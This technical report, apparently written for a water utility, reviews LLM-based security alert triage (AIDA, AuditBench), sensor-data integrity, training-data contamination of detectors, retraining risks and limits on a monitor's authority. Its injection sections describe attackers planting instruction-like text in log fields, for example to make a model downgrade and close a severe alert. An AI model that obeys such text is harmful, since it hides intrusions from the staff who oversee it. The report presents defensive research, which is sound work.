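The test was much easier than its size suggests. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of web scanning, in which an attacker probes a site for hidden folders or for weaknesses in WordPress, a common website program. Two detection rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would catch 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.99, compared with AIDA's 0.96. Nobody could write that filter without seeing the labels, as with Wu and Keogh's one-line solutions to older benchmarks, but a high score on these alerts is still weak evidence that a system can handle a difficult investigation.

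AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that were not web scanning, including one of the two in which the attacker tried to gain higher privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a water company would worry far more about an intruder gaining control than about someone scanning its website.

Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA by studying how the five approaches failed on the 1,247 alerts, then tested it on those same alerts. They tuned its instructions on 170 separate alerts, but those came from the same four days and the same attack. According to the instructions, the alert's own text may be the only evidence in a scan, and the Strategist should lean towards escalating if that text looks like an attacker's tool. This advice is sensible, but it also fits nearly every attack alert in the test.

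Those instructions may matter more than the debate between the roles. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a false alarm. Without these reversals, AIDA would have missed the same 7 attack alerts but escalated 43 harmless ones instead of 12. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the Strategist and Executor alone matched the full system's recall of 93% and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The Judge never ordered a second round with GPT-4.1, the main model, so that part of the design is almost untested on it.

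A utility could therefore start with the cheaper setup of one agent, clear instructions about searches that return nothing, and software that labels each search result. It could add a separate judge if the agent escalated too many harmless alerts.

AIDA missed 1 of 20 attack alerts in a second set of recordings, which covered more kinds of attack, including password cracking and data theft. This is encouraging, but with so few alerts the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 24%, and the recordings come from the same collection as the first set. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once, so it found only the original alert. Separate roles can catch bad reasoning, but they share the same gaps in the evidence, and the Adversary and the Judge agreed to close the alert.

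Attacks were also unusually common in this test. AIDA escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, only about one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack. If AIDA had the same error rates there, fewer than 1% of the alerts it escalated would come from successful attacks.

Results also depend heavily on the model. AIDA's F1 score on the 300 alerts was 0.95 with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, the same as with GPT-4.1. It was 0.72 with GPT-OSS 120B, which is more than ten times as large as Qwen3.5 9B, and 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B. A newer model could do better or worse, so the utility should repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

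### A benchmark with the opposite result

Anand and colleagues tested five other models in 2026 and found mostly false alarms. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios built from the activity logs of Linux and Windows computers. The triage part contains 10 attacks and 15 stretches of harmless activity, which the researchers cut into blocks of up to 400 lines:

| Model | Attacks caught | Harmless blocks flagged |
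|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 10 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 10 | 81% |

The most likely reason for the difference is that these models did not have to search. Anand and colleagues gave them the logs that contained the attack, so they could not be misled by a search that found nothing. The agents in ALERT-BENCH were also much more likely to escalate once they had records to read. The models and instructions differed too, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

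The scoring also makes the models look better at detecting attacks than they are. A model got credit for an attack if it flagged any block of that scenario, while each harmless block was scored separately. A model that flags four-fifths of all blocks will rarely miss an attack but will save its users very little work.

Alarming names caused many of the errors. At least four of the five models made the same 19 false alarms, and in 18 of them they relied on the name of a file or task. Two models took a harmless scheduled task named "clear_logs" as a sign that somebody was destroying evidence. A utility whose engineers give scripts names like that can expect similar false alarms.

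Most false alarms were not shared, however, and 350 came from only one or two models. Requiring two different models to agree might remove many of them, but Anand and colleagues did not measure how many attacks this rule would miss. More specific instructions also reduced false alarms in several tasks. On triage, they improved Llama 4 Maverick's results but worsened Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so a utility should test its instructions on the model that will use them.

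When a model correctly identified an attack, its explanation was usually good. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.8 for triage and between 4.2 and 4.6 for more detailed tasks. Another language model scored the explanations, and its scores were within one point of human judges' scores on 93% of a sample of 30. The scores don't cover false alarms, for which the models also gave written reasons, so staff should not treat a persuasive explanation as a sign that the verdict is right.

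### Why logs are a risky input

A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and it may confuse the two. Many log fields contain words that an outsider chose, such as a user name typed at a login page or an address requested from a website. The monitor has to store these words, since they may be evidence of an attack. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in such data so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker does not need access to the logs, because sending a request to a public server is enough to create an entry.

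*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested injection on invented logs with one small model from 2024. Injection succeeded 26.6% of the time on average without safeguards and 11.8% with the strongest ones. Neither ALERT-BENCH nor AuditBench included injection attempts. AIDA's separate roles might not help much against it, because the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge all read the same records.

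Some of the example utility's data streams are more exposed than others. A pressure reading should be a number, and ordinary software can reject anything else before it reaches a model. Logs from the website, email and remote logins are much riskier, as are customers' complaint forms, which an agent might search to check whether a leak is real.

### Keeping data separate from instructions

The simplest safeguard is to mark every log field as untrusted data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that the markings help but are not enough alone, because the model still reads the text.

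A stronger measure is to remove suspect text before the model sees it. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), which describes a tool that uses a language model to search logs, suggests doing this to log samples. But AIDA's instructions rely on the alert's text to recognise a scan, and an outsider wrote much of that text. If the utility deleted it, the agent would lose the best evidence for the attacks that AIDA caught most reliably.

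A reasonable compromise is to let ordinary software read the risky field and pass only facts about it to the model. The software might report that a web request matched a known scanning tool, or that a login used a 14-character name not on the staff list. An analyst could still open the original. These facts omit anything the software was not written to look for, so the utility should escalate alerts in which the missing text could change the verdict.

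### Marking where each field came from

Parts of a single record can deserve very different amounts of trust. In the network record from 03:12, the utility's own equipment measured some values, while the laptop supplied others:

| Field | Value | Source | Can it support closing the alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:12:41 | Utility's network equipment | Yes |
| Sender | office-laptop-22 | The laptop's own settings | No |
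| Receiver | pump-controller-08 | Utility's equipment list | Yes |
| Port and size | 502, 12 bytes | Utility's network equipment | Yes |

An intruder could give another computer the name office-laptop-22, so the agent should not conclude from the name alone that the sender is harmless. A login with the engineer's security key would be better evidence. The last column follows the rule that anything an outsider could have written may make an alert more suspicious but may never help to close it.

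The labels have to stay attached to the data through every step of the investigation. If the agent first writes a summary that says "the engineer's laptop read a setting" and then decides from the summary, nobody can tell that the laptop itself supplied the name. Pandey and Bhujang recommend preserving the source of each field throughout the system, including on the analyst's screen.

An intruder could exploit the rule by creating many suspicious entries to keep the staff busy. Grouping escalations by sender limits the damage, as long as the utility's own equipment supplies the sender's address.

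### Requiring evidence that software can check

The agent should cite a specific record for every claim it uses to close an alert. Ordinary software can then confirm that the record exists, that it contains the stated value and that its time fits. For the message to the pump controller, the agent might make three claims:

| Claim | Record cited | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer was on call | Duty roster, 5 October | Confirmed |
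| The engineer logged in remotely at 03:05 | Remote-access log | Confirmed |
| The message only read a setting | Network log, 03:12:41 | Not supported: the log does not record the type of command |

The agent's explanation sounds complete, but the check found nothing in the records to support the third claim. That claim may well be true, but without support the alert has to go to a person.

Short reasons make this easier. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained models to give three to five brief points of evidence before each verdict. They report that, in their own test, these models graded the risk of alerts correctly 94.2% of the time, 4.1 percentage points better than models that wrote out long reasoning. Their models can also run on an organisation's own computers, so sensitive logs do not have to leave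 the site. However, a language model wrote the training examples by explaining answers it had been given. The points can therefore be justifications after the fact, so each one should be checked against the logs.

Before the agent accepts that a search found nothing, the software should check whether the same search returns the record that set off the alert. If it doesn't, the search is probably faulty. If it returns only that record, as in AIDA's miss on the second set of recordings, the agent should widen the time range or search for the sender instead of the exact address. An alert should stay open if the only reason to close it is that several searches found nothing.

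### Containing the searches

Some tools let the model write its own search programs. This is more flexible than a fixed list of searches but also riskier, because an injected instruction could end up in a program that runs on the utility's computers. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* runs such programs in an isolated environment with no outbound network connection, so they cannot send the logs outside. For logs that outsiders can influence, it also suggests having a person review each program before it runs on a critical source.

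The same paper suggests generating the search several times and comparing the results, which should expose random mistakes. This offers less protection against an injected instruction that works every time, because every run would return the same wrong answer.

An agent needs only read access to the logs for triage. Whether to let it change anything in the plant is a separate decision with much larger risks.

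### Keeping people in charge of severe alerts

Even with these safeguards, the utility should not let a model close a severe alert without a person's approval. Pandey and Bhujang recommend treating the model's output as advice in such cases. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts, not as a replacement.

The utility has time for this, since the 7 or so high-priority alerts in its daily budget would take about three and a half hours at half an hour each. The severity should come from the utility's list of critical equipment. If the model assigned it, an injected instruction could make the model downgrade an alert and then close it.

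The reviewer also needs to reach an independent judgement. A reviewer who sees "harmless, 95% confident" at the top of the screen may agree without checking the records. It would be better to show the records first and the model's verdict last, and to make the reviewer name the record that justifies closing the alert. For the message at 03:12, the reviewer would find that no record shows whether the laptop changed a setting, and could phone the engineer to ask.

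## Protecting the monitor from false readings and corrupted training data

Checking an agent's claims against the records helps only if the records are true. If an intruder had altered the network log from 03:12, both the agent and its reviewer could have reasoned correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

A monitor can make errors because it receives false readings during operation, or because its detector learned what is normal from data that contained faults or attacks, a problem called training-data contamination.

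| | False readings now | Contaminated training data |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental causes | A sensor ages, sticks or loses its calibration; a clock runs slow | A leak that nobody noticed, or an attack with the wrong dates in the event log, stays in the data as "normal" |
| Deliberate causes | An intruder or employee tampers with a sensor, a gateway or the messages between them | Somebody edits stored readings or labels, or sends false readings that later become training data |
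| What the operator sees | Plausible values that don't match what the plant is doing | True values, even unusual ones, with a low anomaly score and no alert |
| What ends the problem | Repairing or securing the source | Retraining the detector on better data |

False readings that nobody notices can also end up in the training data, so a level sensor that stuck last spring may still cause misses long after it was replaced.

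Accidents are probably the more common cause. SecureWorld's *Garbage In, Breach Out* (2026) argues that most bad sensor data come from cheap or ageing hardware, though it gives no figures. Its example is gas sensors, which lose sensitivity and respond more slowly with age but keep reporting plausible numbers. It also warns that contractors and maintenance teams often install sensors that never appear in the security team's inventory. The example utility should start by listing its 50,000 sensors, with an owner and a calibration date for each.

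Deliberate attacks can be harder to spot. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an intruder who controlled only some of a detector's inputs could still mislead it.

### Authenticated devices and timestamps

A device can show where a reading came from by attaching a short code calculated from the reading and a secret key. The receiver, which also has the key, repeats the calculation. If somebody changes 4.82 bar to 5.00 bar on the way, the codes no longer match and the receiver rejects the message. The receiver also rejects messages from a computer that falsely identifies itself as sensor PT-0417, because that computer doesn't have the key.

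The code should also cover the time and a running count of messages. Otherwise, an intruder could record ordinary readings and resend them during an attack with codes that are still valid. The receiver can reject any message with a repeated count and raise an alert if the count skips ahead. Devices also need a reliable shared clock, because comparing two sensors' readings makes sense only if they were taken at the same time.

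Many industrial networks have none of these protections. In February 2026 guidance quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, CISA wrote that many operators still use old protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks, which lets an intruder impersonate a device or change a message in transit. The original version of Modbus, the protocol in the 03:12 record, has no authentication. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) reports that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades and that CISA interviewed operators to find out why so few use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of interrupting service among the reasons.

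An operator can keep old equipment and add gateways that authenticate the traffic between parts of the network. Help Net Security points out that this protects only what the gateways cover. If the utility put one gateway at the edge of each site, an intruder inside a pump house could still send false readings to that site's gateway, which would pass them on with a valid code.

Even full authentication proves only who sent a reading. A pressure sensor with a blocked inlet will send wrong values with valid authentication codes, and so will a device whose software an intruder controls.

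### Independent sensors

If two level sensors on a tank disagree, the utility knows that at least one is faulty, but not which. With three sensors, it can use the middle reading. If they read 3.10, 3.12 and 2.40 metres, the level is probably about 3.1 metres and the third sensor needs attention.

Comparing sensors catches false readings only if the sensors fail for different reasons. Three identical sensors will all report the same wrong level if a technician calibrated them with the same faulty instrument. An ultrasonic sensor above the water and a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank make a better pair, since foam can mislead the ultrasonic sensor and sediment can block the pressure sensor. They should also report through different gateways, so that an intruder who takes over one gateway can't change both readings.

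CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sources, including their own senses and readings of vibration, temperature and voltage. A worker who reads a gauge on the side of a tank, for example, gets a value that has not crossed the network.

Installing three of each sensor would be far too expensive for a utility with 50,000 sensors. It makes sense to add sensors where a false reading could endanger people, such as at chlorine dosing, and elsewhere to use physical laws to check the existing sensors' readings against each other.

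### Checking readings against physical law

The water in a tank can change only by the difference between what flows in and what flows out. For a tank with vertical sides:

rise in level per hour = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 50 m², with 120 m³ an hour flowing in and 100 m³ an hour flowing out. The level must rise by 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4 metres an hour. If the level sensor reads a steady 3.00 metres, at least one reading is wrong or the sensors don't measure every flow. A detector that checks each sensor separately would find nothing wrong.

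The check must run long enough for the level to change measurably, and it must allow for sensor error. In 10 seconds the level should rise by only about a millimetre, less than the error of many level sensors. Suppose each flow meter can be off by 2% and each level reading by 1 centimetre. After 15 minutes the level should have risen by 10 centimetres, give or take about 4, so an unchanged reading would fail the check. However, a leak of 4 m³ an hour would stay within the tolerance however long the utility waited, because errors in the flow meters could account for a difference of up to 4.4 m³ an hour.

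A failed check doesn't show which reading is wrong. The level sensor may be stuck, the inflow meter may read too high, or the outflow meter may read too low. All three could be correct if the tank is overflowing or leaking 20 m³ an hour. Another check can often narrow down the cause. If a separate meter at the pumping station that feeds the tank also shows 120 m³ an hour, the inflow reading is probably right.

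Engineers can write similar rules for much of a water network. *INVARLLM* (2024), which uses a language model to help find such rules, describes flow balances between parts of a plant and rules that relate flow to pressure or to tank level. Other rules connect equipment to its effects, such as one in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) that requires the meter beside an open valve to show some flow.

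The number of attacks these rules catch depends mainly on where a plant has meters. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, tested them on the SWaT water-treatment recordings, which contain 35 attacks. Their software derived the rules from an attack-free recording and set each tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the normal errors. In one attack, a tank's level reading fell by a millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling, which broke the balance rule.

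Five rules caught 12 of the 35 attacks, and nine rules caught 20. An earlier audit of the same plant, which Nijsse and colleagues cite, found that rules of this kind caught 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. They missed attacks on stages without meters and changes small enough to pass for normal noise. How well the approach works also depends on the process. On a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, the software found only three weak rules, and they caught none of the fabricated data.

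These checks test whether readings agree with each other, so they miss an attack in which an intruder falsifies every reading in a rule consistently. Suppose the real outflow from the tank is 140 m³ an hour and the level is falling. An intruder who controls both the outflow meter and the level sensor could report an outflow of 100 m³ an hour and a matching rise in level. The reported readings would then balance even though the tank was emptying.

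Overlapping rules make this harder. Water leaving the tank also affects flows and pressures further along the network, so an intruder would have to falsify those readings too. But someone who controls the central database could change all of them at once, so the utility should get a few important readings by a separate route, such as an independent radio link or a daily reading by hand.

The physical rules can also miss genuine old readings that are replayed. When Nijsse and colleagues rearranged blocks of real recordings, no more than 0.36% of the rows broke a rule on average, because the physics was correct within each block. The timestamps and message counts described above are a better defence against replayed data.

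### What contaminated training data did to 11 detectors

A detector can also fail when every incoming reading is true. Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data, then trained them again after corrupting those data in one of three ways:

- **Random injection** adds randomly chosen attack records and treats them as normal. This can happen by accident if an event log has missing or wrong times, or if somebody merges data files carelessly.
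- **Similarity-targeted injection** adds the attack records that are closest to the average normal record.
- **Feature noise** alters some of the normal records by small random amounts, typically about 15% of each measurement's usual scatter.

The corrupted records amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. The researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds, giving 396 contaminated training runs and 33 clean ones. They set each detector's threshold on clean, labelled data and tested the detector on further clean data.

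The table gives each detector's F1 score after clean training and its largest average loss in any of the 12 combinations. The last column shows the difference between the two.

| Detector | Clean F1 | Largest loss | F1 after that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (rebuilds sequences) | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (density of nearby records) | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detector (angles to nearby records) | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.20 |
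| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours (distance to nearby records) | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM (boundary around normal data) | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Histograms of each measurement | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant (distance from a robust centre) | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.60 |

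The detectors that scored best on clean data were mostly the easiest to damage. Random injection at 1% cut the score of the LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that reads 30 successive records at a time, from 0.881 to about 0.440. It also cut the scores of the local outlier factor from 0.876 to 0.398, the angle-based detector from 0.874 to 0.305, and nearest neighbours from 0.848 to 0.335.

In their worst conditions, the three detectors that rely on nearby records scored between 0.20 and 0.22. About 12% of the test records came from attacks, so a program that flagged every record would score 0.22.

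These methods probably fail so quickly because they judge a new record by the training records most like it, so a handful of stored attack records can make the next attack look familiar. PCA relies on patterns across the whole training set, which 1% of the records can barely change. VACE and LEAP, the strongest recent detectors in the earlier benchmark table, also compare new data with normal examples and may share the weakness, but Ozbek and colleagues did not test them.

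Random injection generally did the most harm. Attack records close to the average normal record often did less harm in small amounts, perhaps because they covered a narrower range of attacks. Noise made little difference, but the study tested only small, random noise. A sensor that drifts in one direction for months could do much more harm.

The isolation forest's score did not drop, but that stability alone is not enough to recommend it. Even with clean training data, it missed 42% of attack records, compared with 31% for PCA and 20% for the plain autoencoder. PCA had the highest score after its largest drop and took 1.5 seconds to train, so it looks like the best compromise in this test.

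That result may not hold elsewhere, because the study used a single dataset and tuned the detectors unevenly. The researchers searched 426 configurations of the plain autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, but left most of the other detectors at or near their default settings. They also had clean, labelled data for setting thresholds. A utility whose records contain undetected faults would probably set its thresholds from the same flawed data, which could make the damage worse.

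The way the researchers divided the records may also have exaggerated the damage. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they divided them at random, so an attack record injected into the training data could come from almost the same moment as one in the test set. Detectors that look for similar records would be especially sensitive to this. They might still have caught an attack that differed from the injected ones.

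The study also did not test an attacker who tailors the bad data to a particular detector. Older research cited by Ozbek and colleagues found that deliberate contamination could distort PCA in particular. PCA's good result in this study is therefore better evidence that it tolerates careless record-keeping than that it resists sabotage.

Even small amounts are worrying for the example utility. If it trains on eight months of data, 1% is about two and a half days. A leak that took a long weekend to find could contaminate that much of a sensor's training data.

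### How retraining can hide a growing fault

Normal data change over time. This drift makes a trained detector less accurate, and the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data. Nobody can check all of those data by hand, so it is convenient but risky to use everything that raised no alert.

Suppose the utility uses three-sigma limits for a pressure sensor with a mean of 5.0 bar and a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. A slowly growing leak lowers the mean by 0.05 bar a month. Each month, the monitor recalculates the limits from the previous month's unflagged readings:

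| Month of the leak | Mean pressure, in bar | Lower limit with monthly retraining | Original lower limit | Readings below the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.85 | 4.60 | 4.70 | 7% |
| 6 | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.70 | 50% |
| 9 | 4.55 | 4.30 | 4.70 | 93% |
| 12 | 4.40 | 4.15 | 4.70 | 99.9% |

The retrained limit falls as fast as the pressure, so only about 0.6% of readings fall below it, and the alert rate stays low and constant while the leak grows for a year. With the original limit, the change would have been easy to notice by the sixth month.

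Leaving out flagged readings doesn't solve this, because the slow fault never gets flagged. It can also exclude the data the detector most needs. If a new pump raises the pressure by 1 bar overnight, every new reading will raise an alert, none will enter the training data, and the detector will never adjust.

An intruder can exploit a detector's periodic retraining on data that raised no alert. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied industrial detectors that retrain this way and describes how gradual false readings could shift what they accept as normal.

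*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the rule of thumb that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be a reasonable first guess, but a growing leak and a patient intruder both produce slow changes. The utility should look for a physical explanation before it accepts either kind of change as normal.

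Updating the model continuously can make the problem worse, because bad data take effect at once. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested five classifiers that learn from each new record of network traffic from connected devices. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, one classifier's F1 score fell from 0.911 to 0.259. Two others stayed at 0.914, but their results are identical to those of a program that gives every record the most common label. They may therefore have seemed robust only because they had learned almost nothing.

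The study also tested adding more corrupted examples during training as a defence. This helped some classifiers and harmed others. In one case it lowered the F1 score from 0.911 to 0.124 when there was no attack.

### Why never retraining also fails

Freezing the detector avoids these risks, but the detector will gradually stop matching the plant, for example when a new housing estate raises demand or engineers replace a pump. Sensors also change. Nijsse and colleagues found that the baselines of SWaT's chemical analysers had shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between recordings, so they left those instruments out of their detector.

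If 1% of the example utility's sensors, or 500, shifted that far, they would exceed a three-sigma limit almost constantly. At one alert per sensor-hour, they would raise 12,000 alerts a day against a budget of 144. Staff would probably mute the alerts and would then miss real faults at those sensors.

Retraining is not always the right response, however. If a chlorine analyser's readings have moved but laboratory samples show that the water has not changed, the analyser needs recalibrating. Retraining on its readings would make the detector treat faulty readings as normal.

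### Checking the training data

The NSA guidance recommends recording where training data came from and every later change to it. People should be able to add to this record but not rewrite it, and whoever makes a change should sign it digitally. The utility should also store a hash of each data file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If the training database fails its certificate check, the guidance says to abort the training run and audit the whole database.

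These measures protect data only after collection. A reading can have a valid signature and still be false, so the utility also needs to check whether the data describe the plant accurately.

Physical rules can also help screen training data. Nijsse and colleagues studied federated learning, in which several sites train a shared detector without exchanging their data. They rejected a site's data if more than 1% of the rows broke a physical rule. All 25 sets of honest data passed, and the highest violation rate among them was 0.51%.

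They also simulated an attacker who controlled three of ten sites, knew the rules and adjusted the false data to satisfy them where possible. The attack lowered the detector's recall for the events the attacker wanted to hide, and the check prevented about 78% of that loss (plausible range 57% to 97%). The check is worthwhile, but it protects only the detection of events that would break one of the rules.

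The utility should then remove data from periods with known faults, attacks or maintenance, using repair records and customer complaints as well as alerts to identify them. Some problems are discovered late, so it should wait before using new data. Nijsse and colleagues cite the security firm Dragos, which found that ransomware groups stayed in industrial networks for 42 days on average. A three-month delay would allow time to discover many such intrusions. It would also make the detector's training data a season out of date, which the utility could partly correct by including checked data from the same season a year earlier.

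The NSA guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the bad examples. This may not be enough for detectors that rely on nearby records. In the SWaT study, normal records outnumbered injected attack records by 100 to 1 at the lowest level of contamination, and the F1 scores of those detectors still fell by more than half.

### A safe retraining procedure

The utility can retrain its detector on checked data in five steps. It should retrain on a schedule and after major changes to the plant, but never automatically.

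1. **Train on a fixed copy of the data.** The record for each detector should list the hashes of its data files, the periods that staff removed and the settings they used. If somebody later discovers a leak that began in March, the utility can then find every version that learned from the affected readings.

2. **Compare the new detector with a frozen reference model.** The reference is an earlier detector that the utility trained on a carefully checked period and never updates. Both should score the same recent data. If the reference flags a sensor and the new detector doesn't, somebody has to find out why. In the pressure example, this comparison would have exposed the leak within a few months. After a genuine change, such as a new pump, the utility will need a new reference for that site, but it should keep the old one.

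3. **Test it on a fixed set of past events.** The new detector should catch every event that the current one catches, without using more alerts. An overall score can hide a serious loss. When Nijsse and colleagues simulated corrupted data from three of ten sites, recall for the targeted attacks fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points with ordinary averaging of the sites' models, but the overall F1 score did not fall at all. The test events should include the simulated faults from the original selection tests, and all of them must stay out of the training data. Even a perfect result has limits: a detector that catches all 60 events in a test could still miss up to about 5% of similar ones.

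4. **Have a second person approve the change.** This person should not have trained the detector, and should see the list of data, the disagreements with the reference model and any events that the new version missed. With 50,000 sensors, nobody can review every difference, so the list should start with the critical equipment and the sensors whose normal range has moved furthest. CISA also advises testing an AI system away from the live plant before putting it into production. The new detector can then run beside the old one for a few weeks, without sending alerts to operators.

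5. **Keep a way back to the old version.** The utility should store the old detector with its threshold and data-preparation settings, because the model file alone may not reproduce its decisions. Staff should practise restoring it. CISA recommends maintaining a known good state and deciding in advance when to fall back on systems without AI. For the utility, those would be fixed limits that an engineer sets and the monitor can't change. After going back, staff should run the old detector on all the readings since the faulty version went live, in case it missed an event that is still in progress.

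## Limiting what the monitoring system can do and what its failure can cost

Going back to an old detector replaces a bad model, but it doesn't help if an intruder controls the monitoring software or an update has crashed it at every site.

The features that make monitors useful also make them attractive to intruders. A monitor reads data from the whole network, so anyone who takes it over can learn how the plant is laid out. It often stores passwords for the devices it checks, and sometimes these also allow changes to the devices' settings. Its software runs at every site, so one faulty update can stop monitoring everywhere at once. Staff also tend to assume that nothing is wrong when they get no alerts, so they may not notice if an intruder switches off the alerts from a pumping station.

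### What happened at SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that monitors servers and network equipment for companies and government agencies. According to a timeline SolarWinds published in January 2021, intruders got into its systems in September 2019. They first tested whether they could add code to Orion unnoticed, and in February 2020 they began adding a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to control the program. Their malware on the computers that built each new version of Orion replaced a source file with an altered one. SolarWinds then signed the finished software with its certificate, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine.

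Customers began installing the altered version in March 2020 as a routine update. The security firm FireEye discovered the back door that December while investigating a break-in on its own network. Its report, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain* (2020), describes how the code stayed inactive for up to two weeks and then disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic.

SolarWinds told the US financial regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of Orion. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, went further into only a small share of those networks. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims. CISA had by then ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off, so they lost the tool they used to monitor their networks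 when they needed to search those networks for intruders.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers that its product Falcon was monitoring for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a new file of detection settings that triggered such an error. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of rule that could refer to 21 input values when the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. One new rule required a specific value there, which made the program read past the end of the list. CrowdStrike's checking tool approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

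CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Many of the machines crashed again at each restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online. CrowdStrike had released new versions of the program in stages, but it sent this kind of settings file to every customer at once.

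Intruders planted code in one product, and programmers made a mistake in the other. Neither case was a failure of a machine-learned model, but both apply to AI monitors because a supplier can send a new model, threshold or set of instructions to every site in the same way. A model may even be harder to check than ordinary code, since nobody can read its millions of numbers and see that one is wrong.

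### Four levels of authority

The damage a hijacked or mistaken monitor can do depends on its permissions, and many operators don't know what those are. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In the survey, 26% of AI systems already operating in plants could send data or commands back to the control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents weren't sure whether another 26% could. These systems usually involve an AI supplier, a cloud host and an equipment maker, none of which documents whether the combined system can send commands.

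Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a similar gap. Only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of service. Two security companies sponsored that survey, and SANS's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) also lists a sponsor, so both surveys come from a market that gains from worry. An operator can check its own position without them, by listing every action the monitor could take and giving each one a level:

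| Level | What justifies it | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only: the monitor scores data and raises alerts | Staff have time to investigate the alerts | It flags low pressure on a main |
| 2. Recommend: it proposes an action and a person carries it out | The person can see the evidence and has time to refuse | It suggests closing two valves around a burst |
| 3. Take reversible action | Waiting for a person would probably cost more than a wrong action, and staff can fully undo it | It blocks office-laptop-22 from pump-controller-08 for 30 minutes |
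| 4. Take irreversible action | Serious harm would come before anyone could respond, and engineers have tested a simple rule for that case | It shuts down a treatment works |

Level 2 can turn into level 3 without anyone deciding it should. Operators who have accepted the last 200 recommendations may have stopped reading them. If so, the monitor is in effect acting alone, without the limits that level 3 requires. An occasional deliberately wrong recommendation, given in training and not on the live plant, would show whether operators still check the recommendations.

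Blocking the laptop is a good candidate for level 3. The block cuts off a real intruder within seconds. If the monitor is wrong, the engineer on call loses remote access for half an hour, but can phone the control room to get it back sooner, and the pump keeps running under its local controller.

Shutting down a treatment works is reversible for perhaps an hour, because restarting it later doesn't undo the effects of losing supply. The tank from the earlier example has a floor area of 50 m² and a water level of 3 metres, so it holds 150 m³. If a wrong shutdown stops the inflow while 100 m³ an hour flows out, the tank is empty after 90 minutes, and customers higher up lose pressure before that. Hydrants may then fail during a fire. Dirty groundwater can enter the pipes through leaks, so the utility may have to tell customers to boil their water for days. Restarting the flow also stirs up sediment.

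If ordinary alerts could cause shutdowns, mistaken shutdowns would be common. At the budgeted threshold, about 7% of alerts are real, so roughly 13 out of 14 shutdowns would be mistakes. Even at the strictest threshold in the earlier table, almost one in five would be a mistake.

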